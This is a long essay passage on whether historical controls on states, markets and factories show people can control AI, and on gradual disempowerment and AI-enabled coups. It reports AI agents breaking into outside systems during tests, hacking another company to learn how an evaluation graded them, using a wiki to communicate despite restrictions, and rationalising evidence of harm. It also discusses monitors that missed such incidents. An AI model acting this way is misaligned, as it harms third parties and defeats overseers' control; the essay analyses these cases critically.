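Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, disputes the history. He points out that feudalism also spread over much of the globe, and that the British and Bolivian states, which were shaped by colonialism, war and revolution, do not share a single design. He also objects to Runciman's claim that "we" handed over control of our lives. The Indians who died as a result of British rule and the Native Americans whom settlers massacred handed over nothing, and Eagleton calls what happened to them "a smash-and-grab". Runciman could accept all this and still say that the modern state spread. But it does affect the precedent argument, because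 the claim that people have lived with these powers for centuries describes only those who survived them.

Runciman uses the past to warn as well as to reassure. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), a public conversation about the book, he calls states and corporations the engines of prosperity and also "the things that will kill us". He lists killer robots, climate change, engineered or escaped diseases, and nuclear war as the main threats to humanity, and notes that all four are in the hands of states and corporations. A president can start a nuclear war by pressing a button only because a state has built the system that the button triggers.

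He also worries about what states will do with AI. Two nuclear powers in a standoff are playing chicken, in which each does better if the other believes it won't back down. A state could make its threat more believable by showing that AI has replaced some of the people who might hesitate to carry it out.

Runciman's hope depends on how people design the institutions that control AI. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of Runciman's book, Smith explains that Runciman sees states and corporations as both a model for AI and the best means of restraining it. These institutions would have to act soon, while AI can still be constrained, but Smith adds that they currently look unlikely to succeed.

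An example from the conversation shows how hard this can be. Runciman spoke just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He took this as proof that corporate structures matter more than individual genius, since a majority of a six-person board could remove even Altman. But Altman was back within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The board had the legal power to control the company, but it couldn't enforce its decision without the support of staff and investors.

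### Language models as relatives of the market

The other version of the precedent argument responds to a joke in the AI industry that a chatbot is a shoggoth wearing a friendly mask. In H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, shoggoths are shapeless artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) argue in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same kind. In his blog post *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi describes language models as "recent and still-minor members" of this family.

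Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. As Hayek explained, the price of tin summarises what thousands of people know about it. A language model similarly summarises what millions of people have written. Both summaries lose information but are still useful. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, and on the work of the people who rated the model's answers during training.

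In this account, agents perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals, while large models only reorganise what such agents have produced. Farrell and his co-authors therefore think it is a category error to see the models as becoming self-motivated agents, just as it would be to attribute desires to a library catalogue. Farrell puts this most strongly in *Kevin Roose's Shoggoth*, where he sides with those who believe that language models are "incapable of self-motivated agency".

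If this is right, people have no reason to fear that today's models will rebel, but plenty of reason to fear their effects. Farrell and colleagues think these could be comparable to the effects of print, markets or bureaucracy, which displaced whole categories of workers and spread misinformation. People who rely on summaries can also miss a coming disaster. Central banks, for example, reduced the financial economy to a few key numbers and paid little attention to the housing market until it set off the crisis of 2008.

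Societies did find remedies for earlier technologies, such as libel law for print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for American finance. But according to the paper, none of these appeared on its own. Congress created deposit insurance in 1933 and the Commission in 1934, after a stock market crash and thousands of bank failures.

### What the 2026 incidents show about motives

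Developers now let models work as agents for many hours at a time, which provides some evidence about whether the library catalogue is a good comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

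Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. The models were willing to do harm to finish the task, and they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the record with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took harmful actions even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

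Anthropic found no evidence that any model had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. That supports Farrell and his co-authors, since nothing in these incidents looks like a rebellion. But the company was examining its own products, and it relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which had already misled it once. Its assessment shows that the incidents can be explained without hidden motives, but doesn't rule them out. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate independently.

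The incidents are still hard to reconcile with the comparison to a catalogue. These models investigated their surroundings, changed tactics when something failed and kept going for 10 to 34 hours. They met List's three conditions for agency, at least while the task lasted. A defender of the comparison could say that the agent was the whole arrangement of model, software tools and human instructions, which may be a better description, but that arrangement still broke into other people's systems. An agent can also be dangerous without choosing its own goal, like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which gets its goal from its programmers.

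Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a larger case at OpenAI. Hundreds of the company's agents gained access to the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. The people who set the evaluation wanted to know how well the agents could do the work. Training rewards good scores, which is presumably why the agents tried to find out how they were being graded, but nobody wanted them to have that motive.

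The 2025 paper allows that artificial systems could one day be agents, and says only that existing ones were very far from human abilities of this kind. That assessment now looks too confident about AI's ability to carry out plans, though not about its ability to invent goals. Farrell has largely kept his position. He argues in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026), a podcast published in November, that AI mostly recombines existing knowledge and is less suited to open-ended discovery. However, the line between recombination and discovery isn't sharp. Axiom's agents, for example, produced a new result in group theory while checking an old proof.

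### How long Britain took to control its factories

The precedent argument also needs evidence that people brought the older powers under control. Britain's Factory Acts are a good case because they eventually worked and their dates are clear. Around 1800, cotton mills employed young children, many of them orphans or paupers, often for more than twelve hours a day.

| Year | What Parliament did | What remained wrong |
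|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours a day | Enforcement depended on unpaid local visitors, who did little |
| 1819 | Banned children under 9 from cotton mills and limited those under 16 to 12 hours | There were still no professional inspectors |
| 1833 | Limited children under 13 in most textile mills to 48 hours a week and created an inspectorate | Four inspectors had to cover about 3,000 mills |
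| 1847 | Limited women and teenagers in textile mills to 10 hours a day | Owners used shifting relays of workers, which made the limit hard to enforce |
| 1850–1853 | Fixed the times of day between which women and children could work | Most other industries still had no such limits |
| 1864 | Extended the rules to potteries and several other trades | Many workshops remained outside the law |

A child who entered a mill at seven in 1802 was 38 when Parliament created the factory inspectorate in 1833. Even then, each inspector was responsible for about 750 mills. At one visit a day and 300 working days a year, he would have needed two and a half years to visit them all once.

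Children suffered most of the harm, through injuries, damaged health and lost schooling. They couldn't vote, and neither could most of their parents. An alliance of people with different motives eventually forced Parliament to act. Workers organised committees for shorter hours, and in 1832 doctors testified to a parliamentary committee about crippled children. Tory reformers such as Richard Oastler and Lord Ashley took up the cause. Many landowners disliked the manufacturers, especially after the manufacturers helped to end the tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Once there were inspectors, they also showed Parliament in their reports where the existing law was failing.

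The case supports the claim that people can correct a powerful system, even when its victims have almost no political power. But Parliament took half a century to do this in a single industry. It was also able to keep trying after several failures, because the mills never threatened its ability to do so.

### Capture and lag

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. It would save twice as much money as it cost. But each company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator about $10. The officials who enforce a rule also tend to rely on the industry for information about it. Anthropic, for example, found the 2026 incidents by searching its own records, which outsiders could hardly have done without its help.

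Capture doesn't always make a law worthless. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the Factory Act of 1833 suited owners of large steam-powered mills. Their smaller rivals often relied on water power and needed long hours to make up for time lost when rivers were low. If Marvel is right, a law that helped some manufacturers by hurting their competitors also gave children the first factory inspectors.

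Regulatory lag is the delay between a harm and a rule that works. It includes the time people take to notice the harm, agree on what to do, pass a law and enforce it. In the factory case, Parliament passed its first law fairly early, but nobody properly enforced it for the next 31 years.

In a more recent example, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law on advanced AI, in July 2026. The independent audits it requires begin in 2028, about 18 months later. That is quick by the standards of 1802, but by METR's measurements, the length of task that AI agents can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. If that trend continues, the law's first auditors will examine models that can handle tasks more than 20 times as long as those available when it was signed could.

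### Which of the old controls would work on AI

Three American states have applied familiar controls to the companies that build the most advanced models.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
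| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

A deadline for reporting incidents helps only after a company knows that one has happened. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August. California's law also counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that physically hurts nobody would probably not qualify under that heading.

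*Fines and liability.* New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A lawsuit could cost far more, and companies change their behaviour to avoid lawsuits. But a claimant has to show which system caused the harm and who was responsible for it, which is difficult when agents from several companies work together.

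*Audits.* An AI auditor has to predict what a model will do elsewhere from what it does in a test, whereas a factory inspector could count the children in a mill, unless the owner had hidden them. Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. When the company later recreated the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so their behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how they would behave if they believed the situation was real. Audits are still useful for finding faults in security and record-keeping that don't depend on the model's behaviour.

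Whistleblowers can act as a check on AI companies, as on any other company, because employees see things outsiders can't. California's whistleblower protections would be much less useful in an organisation where AI agents did nearly all the work and few people saw any of it.

*Dissolution.* A government can close a company, though this can take a long time. The British Parliament first put the East India Company under government supervision in 1773 and dissolved it in 1874. Switching off an AI system is much easier if one developer runs it in its own data centres. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy. Those copies work exactly as before, whereas the former employees of a closed company have to rebuild it from scratch.

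Farrell and Shalizi put most of their hope in rival powers. They write, "We eke out freedom by setting one against another" (quoted in the blog post *Popular Tropes*, 2023). Bureaucracies limit markets, and elections limit bureaucrats. Governments can still defeat even the largest technology companies when they want to. Runciman's example is Libra, the planned currency that Facebook announced in June 2019. He says the US Treasury killed it at once. The government did win, but the project's backers didn't give up until January 2022.

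It is less clear that one AI can check another. Anthropic tested whether its new monitoring systems would have caught the 2026 incidents. Systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But one type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Runciman also raises the possibility that states, corporations and AI might cooperate and leave people out. A government that relies on a company's AI for its defence may be reluctant to restrain that company.

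Elections give voters control over AI only through governments, because nobody elects an AI or the head of a company. This control is slow, since terms last for years and voters care about many other things. But the other legal controls wouldn't last long under a government that didn't want them.

### A corporate form for AI agents

Lawmakers could treat AI agents as a new kind of company, instead of controlling only the companies that make AI. Such a law would have to identify individual agents, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an example of why this is difficult. A man accepts an AI assistant's offer to improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some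 of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible or even how many there were.

They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. AI agents would run it, but its owners would have to be identifiable humans. Each action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so a court could trace a harmful action to the owners and hold them responsible if they could reasonably have prevented it.

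The proposal is also meant to influence the agents themselves, by the following steps:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goals are, it needs money and computing power to achieve them.
2. Under the proposed law, agents would hold these resources through A-corps.
3. The agents in charge of an A-corp would therefore have good reason to give control only to other agents that share their goals.
4. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources or lose them, and eventually fail.
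5. The survivors would have fairly consistent goals and something to lose, so the threat of paying damages would deter them.

This is an ingenious use of instrumental convergence. Agents' desire for resources, whatever their goals, is usually a reason for worry, but here it lets a court penalize them by taking resources away. The argument doesn't require agents to be conscious or to care about the law.

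However, deterrence only works on A-corps that judge their situation reasonably well. Mythos 5 explained away evidence that it was doing real harm, and an agent that reasons like this might also explain away the risk of a lawsuit. Damages would not deter an A-corp that expected to become too powerful for any court, a problem the paper discusses under the heading of treacherous turns. The selection in the fourth step also favours whatever keeps an A-corp in business, which could be obeying the law or lobbying to change it. Because software can be copied exactly, successful A-corps could spread either habit much faster than ordinary companies can.

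The A-corp is therefore more promising as a way to deal with fraud, accidents and broken contracts than with a struggle over who is in charge. Human ownership is an important safeguard, but owners who don't understand what their A-corp does may have little more control over it than small shareholders have over a multinational.

### Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

The most serious objection to the precedent argument is about speed. Past powers grew slowly enough for people to make mistakes, notice them and try again. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), a post on the economist Brad DeLong's blog, favors the comparison with markets and bureaucracies but accepts that the new shoggoths are "no longer slow, but fast, adaptive, and—potentially—autonomous".

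The cotton industry mechanized quickly for its time. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and about 100,000 in 1833, a doubling roughly every four or five years. Parliament could barely keep up, and METR's measure of what AI agents can do has been doubling in months. But the number of looms measures how widely mill owners had adopted a technology, while METR measures what a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

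The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer the speed objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by separating the invention of new methods from the slower work of turning them into products, persuading people to use them and reorganising industries around them. People and institutions limit the speed of these later stages, especially where a mistake could kill someone. Factories could use electric power from the 1880s, but most of the gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors. Hospitals, courts and banks may take years to start relying on AI for important decisions, however quickly the models improve. Farrell similarly notes in the podcast with Sahay that past industrial revolutions took decades.

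This is a strong reply to forecasts that AI will transform the whole economy within a year or two. It also means much of the damage from bad uses of AI should appear gradually, as the damage from factories did, leaving time for new rules. Correction can sometimes be quick, since Anthropic's newer models behaved substantially better in the recreated incident within months, whereas Parliament took decades to deal with child labour.

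It is less convincing about the 2026 incidents, which happened during tests, because the organisations that the agents broke into had not adopted those agents. Slow adoption protects a hospital from relying too soon on a bad diagnosis system, but not from an attack by somebody else's AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer their 2026 essay as a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment. Both sides have a point. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. That lapse was an ordinary security failure with an ordinary remedy. But Anthropic also says that its models should behave well when other safeguards fail, and in these incidents they didn't. Over a long enough period some safeguard will fail, so good security gives people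 more time to solve the alignment problem but doesn't remove the need to solve it.

Institutions also slow adoption much less inside AI companies. A hospital has to satisfy doctors, insurers and regulators before it changes how it treats patients, but an AI company can mostly decide for itself whether to use its newest model for research. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

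## The argument that institutions serve people only while they need them

Parliament could keep correcting the Factory Acts because people did every part of the job. Inspectors visited the mills, doctors gave evidence, and constables could be sent to a mill owner who ignored a court. The mills also stopped when the workers stayed at home. According to the dependence argument, people have kept states and companies partly under control because these institutions needed them, and AI could end that need. If so, the precedent argument fails for the same reason as the workman's claim about the crane. The new case resembles the old one in many ways but lacks the feature that decided the outcome.

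### Six claims about people and the systems they run

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned: deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these become weaker.
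4. The systems already reward some results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Misalignment in one system can spread to others, as when a company turns its wealth into political influence.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

None of these steps requires an AI to rebel or even to want anything. The paper applies them to the economy, culture and the state.

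People are both the economy's final customers and its workforce. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own reasons, and because somebody pays the customer for working too. If machines did all this work, the wages would stop, and so would the spending that depends on them. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved on to other jobs, but AI might be able to do those jobs as well.

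Rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe. In a simplified model in the paper, wages grow while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change.

In culture, a belief or custom has always needed people to pass it on, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because people found it entertaining, so it is only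 a faint sign of a culture that could spread without people.

The state needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and apply the law, which gives them some power over it. A government that taxed AI companies, patrolled with machines and let software interpret its laws would have much less reason to keep its citizens educated or content.

The difference between relative and absolute disempowerment applies to all three systems. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than ever but who have little influence in the states where they live. In politics, relative disempowerment could mean low crime, excellent public services and elections that hardly affect anything. Absolute disempowerment would go beyond poverty. People could no longer understand the law or protect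 themselves from a state that regarded them as a nuisance.

The second claim is the weakest part of the argument, because the paper doesn't measure how much of the alignment comes from reliance on people and how much from votes, laws and conscience. If institutions serve people mainly because people vote, people could lose their jobs and still keep control.

### Christiano and Critch

Two earlier accounts describe how people could lose control without any single machine seizing it. *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), has two parts, the first of which is about goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce *reported* crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and a system that tries millions of strategies will find many ways to discourage complaints. Investors could become richer on paper while their advisers manipulated them into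 thinking that their money was changing the world. People would correct these measures for a while, but Christiano expects the corrections to eventually become too complicated for human reasoning and to need machines too.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well to get it. Tests for good behaviour might then select systems that were good at passing them. These systems would cooperate until a crisis, such as a war or cyberattack, left people unable to recover from many failures at once. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems.

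The 2026 break-ins fit the first part better than the second, because OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to get a better score and Anthropic's were trying to finish their tasks.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), by another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, is about harmful processes with no single agent behind them. In its main story, companies buy software that makes better decisions than their managers. Those that rely on it most grow fastest, so the others copy them. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually replace their remaining staff, who get generous retirement packages. The companies keep increasing production until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

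Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, managers lose their jobs first. In another, engineers do, and in a third, the banks automate and keep up with the companies. They all end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Reforming one company in such a process achieves little, so Critch wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

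This is the competitive trap with machines among the competitors, but it's less obvious why the owners would let it continue. An AI that really did what a company's directors wanted would warn them that they were about to suffocate. Governments would have similar advisers, and they have gone to war over much smaller threats. In one of Critch's versions, people do appeal to their governments, but by then closing the companies would mean fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. So the story works only if the AI is badly aligned with its owners or people recognise the danger and still act too late.

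### People's work and people's obedience

The phrase "human participation" covers two different needs that institutions have. An employer needs people to work, while a ruler also needs them to obey, especially those with weapons. A ruler could still need their obedience even if machines did every other job.

In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms tried to take over the government. An elite KGB unit, Alfa, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work, because a ruler may find someone else who will obey. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order.

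Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to obey the law, and a government might then install those systems in its army.
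- A small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The proposed remedies include AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and rules that give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

A coup of this kind could happen well before machines replaced most workers, because it would require only enough capable systems in the right places. Some of these would have to be physical, since software alone can't occupy a parliament building. A coup would also produce a master in Pettit's ordinary sense, the person who organised it, whereas gradual disempowerment might leave nobody in charge.

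### What a strike costs an employer

A simple example shows how bargaining changes when workers can be replaced. Suppose Marta's warehouse takes in $100,000 a day, pays its packers $60,000, and spends $20,000 on rent and other costs that continue during a strike. The packers strike for a raise. The table shows the warehouse's daily accounts, in thousands of dollars, before machines can do the packing and after the owner can hire machines at two different prices.

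| | Normal day | Strike, no machines | Strike, machines cost 70 | Strike, machines cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wages or machine hire | 60 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit | 20 | −20 | 10 | 30 |
| Daily cost of the strike to the owner | – | 40 | 10 | −10 |

Without machines, the strike costs the owner $40,000 a day. If the packers want another $5,000 a day, a 30-day strike costs as much as 240 days of the raise, so a sensible owner will probably negotiate. If machines can do the packers' work for $70,000 a day, the strike costs the owner only $10,000 a day, and the packers can't push the wage bill above $70,000 for long. If the machines cost $50,000 a day, the owner gains from the strike and has a reason to dismiss the packers even if they never strike. So as machines get cheaper, workers lose bargaining power before they lose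 their jobs.

The example assumes that the machines are ready at once and work as well as people. It also leaves out customers who might boycott the warehouse and laws that protect strikers. But employers have also replaced strikers with other people. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept many flights going, and the union did not survive.

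### States that live on oil

Nobody has seen a state that needs no human labour, but some states get most of their money from oil and need little from taxpayers. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a government becomes less answerable to people when it depends on them less. A government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and important families, and citizens who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics.

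Saudi Arabia fits this description well, but Norway doesn't. Norwegian companies and the state have earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, yet Norway is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had long had universal suffrage, independent courts and a professional civil service when it discovered its first big oilfield in 1969. Norwegians put much of the oil money into a public fund and limited how much of it a government may spend each year.

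Norway shows that good institutions can survive when the state has a large income that doesn't come from taxing people. But the Norwegian state still taxes its people heavily, most adults have jobs, and the police and soldiers are human, so Norway isn't evidence that good institutions could survive without needing people at all.

Statistical findings on oil and democracy are also mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tend to be less democratic than other countries. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian; some of the dictatorships had been dictatorships before they found oil.

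The Gulf states raise a harder problem for the dependence argument. In Qatar, the people whose labour the country most needs have had the fewest rights. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do almost all the private-sector work, but until reforms between 2016 and 2020, most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Qatari citizens do much less of this work, yet they receive free health care, free education and well-paid government jobs.

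The two kinds of need explain part of this. Qatar's rulers need the citizens' loyalty. They also need migrant labour, but they can replace any particular migrant. Citizens are also the rulers' relatives, neighbours and fellow Qataris, however, and this may protect them whether or not the rulers need them.

### Why masters did not free the people they needed

Slavery is the strongest historical objection to the idea that being useful protects people. In 1860 the economy of the American South depended on nearly four million enslaved people, and their owners went to war to keep them enslaved rather than grant them rights.

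In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar explained why a need for labour can lead to force. He argued that a farming society can have any two of free land, free workers, and landowners who don't work, but never all three. Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land. A landlord must offer them about 100 to hire them, and so keeps nothing. If the government ties the family to the estate, the landlord can leave them 60 sacks and take 40, minus the cost of guards. Once all the land is occupied and the family could get only 60 elsewhere, the landlord can hire them for 60 and save the expense of guards.

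Domar had Russia in mind, where the state bound peasants to their landlords in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries while the country was gaining huge areas of thinly populated land. But in western Europe, serfdom declined after the Black Death of 1347–1351 killed at least a third of the population and made labour very scarce. Domar acknowledged this problem and concluded that politics must matter too.

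Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky offered a way to reconcile the two cases in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, scarce labour has two opposite effects. It raises the price of what workers produce, so an employer gains more by forcing them to work harder. It also improves workers' other options, such as a job in a nearby town, so they are harder to hold and force is less worthwhile. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger and decreases if the second is. Peasants in western Europe generally had more towns to run to than those in the east.

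So an institution's need for people helps them only if they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this. They say economies and states have done abhorrent things while relying on people, and claim only that this reliance set some limit, since a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

Even this limit didn't protect people whose masters could replace them. On the sugar plantations of the eighteenth-century Caribbean, deaths among enslaved people outnumbered births, and planters bought more people from Africa. After Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, planters in its colonies had more reason to keep enslaved people alive, and some took better care of pregnant women and infants. But their need for labour gave them no reason to free anyone, and slavery continued there until the 1830s.

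Marxists see the same reliance on labour as a source of domination. In their view, capitalists need workers and so must keep them without property, and Marx thought that a "reserve army" of unemployed people helped to hold down everyone else's wages. But he also thought that this need for workers gave them the power to overthrow capitalism. If machines removed the need, they could end both exploitation and the workers' power.

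The Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued in *Class Counts* (1997) that an exploiter needs the people it exploits, but an oppressor who wants only their land would be better off if they disappeared. He contrasted South Africa, where white employers relied on black workers, with North America, where settlers mostly wanted the land and killed or drove out the people living on it. This contrast is probably the best historical evidence for the dependence argument. Africans under apartheid were not free, but they could strike, and their strikes helped end it.

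### The fall in American workers' share

Workers' share of income in the United States has reached a record low, which might suggest that the economy already needs them less. The official figure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By that measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

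Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The 60% covers the whole economy, while the official series covers only businesses outside farming and so leaves out government. The 49.6% counts employees' pay but not what self-employed people earn from their own work. Some of the apparent fall from 60% is therefore due to different definitions.

The fall within the official series is real, but AI can't have caused most of it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. This also casts some doubt on the paper's claim that labour's share has been remarkably stable. A share of income is also a poor measure of bargaining power, since a few hundred signallers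 can stop a railway even though their pay is a tiny part of its costs.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for treating people as onlookers. He objects that both describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, he says, companies get richer and lobby harder as jobs disappear, but nobody forms a party, burns down a data centre or elects a government that bans the product.

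He identifies several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- People respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it's true. Customers who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.
- Those who lose from AI may organise against it, and those whose livelihoods depend on it may organise in its defence.
- Countries have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds. The European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States, for example.
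- People who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom may resist it, while others grow attached to AI companions and want more of them.

Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives and might even prevent it from arriving. The open letter from AI company employees and Amodei's proposed law are small examples of people acting on what they expect.

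This is a good criticism of any scenario that unfolds without setbacks. But his historical examples also support the dependence argument. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost because the government had soldiers who would obey it, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, winning limits on the use of AI after a strike of almost five months, because the studios still needed scripts.

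If resistance works mainly while people can withhold something valuable, timing matters a great deal. Jedlička's point about expectations is therefore his most important, because people who see the danger coming can act while they still have leverage. He doesn't promise that they will succeed, and he warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so before.

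### When prices discipline AI

Markets might also restrain misaligned AI without anyone organising. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses an economic model to study this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

In the basic model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some for the firm's work and diverts the rest to something its owner doesn't value, such as getting a high score on a test without solving the problem. The agent cares about both the firm's profit and the score. It goes on diverting capacity until

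*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = (score from one more unit of diversion)

Here *m* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep. Diversion raises the chance, *q*, of a disaster that leaves every firm with only a fraction, *ρ*, of its income, so

*m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*

If disaster would destroy half of all income and has a 10% chance of happening, *m* is 0.95. If the chance rises to 40%, *m* falls to 0.8.

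Prices restrain the agents through wages. Suppose agents at software companies divert a lot of capacity from useful work. Programmers then have less useful AI to work with, so the companies want fewer of them and their wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents shift some capacity back to it.

The risk of disaster has the opposite effect. It reduces the expected profit from useful work but not the score from the test, so agents that expect a disaster divert more, which makes the disaster more likely. The economy can then settle into either of two stable states, with little diversion or a lot. Pinter also finds that firms in a one-sector economy may buy too much AI, because each ignores the risk it creates for the others. In a two-sector economy, they can buy too little in one sector.

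Checking the agents more carefully doesn't always help. If every firm spends more on checks, useful work increases, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checks can work better.

Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values to put into the model. Their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and little extra danger from the shared risk. This is weak evidence, partly because the AI systems were estimating the behaviour of systems like themselves.

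The price mechanism also depends on the need for people that Kulveit and colleagues fear will disappear. It works because firms combine AI with human labour, and workers bear part of the cost through lower wages. In the basic model, wages are a fixed share of output, so the model can't show what happens when that share falls towards zero. An agent that didn't care about profit wouldn't respond to prices.

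### A delegate for everyone

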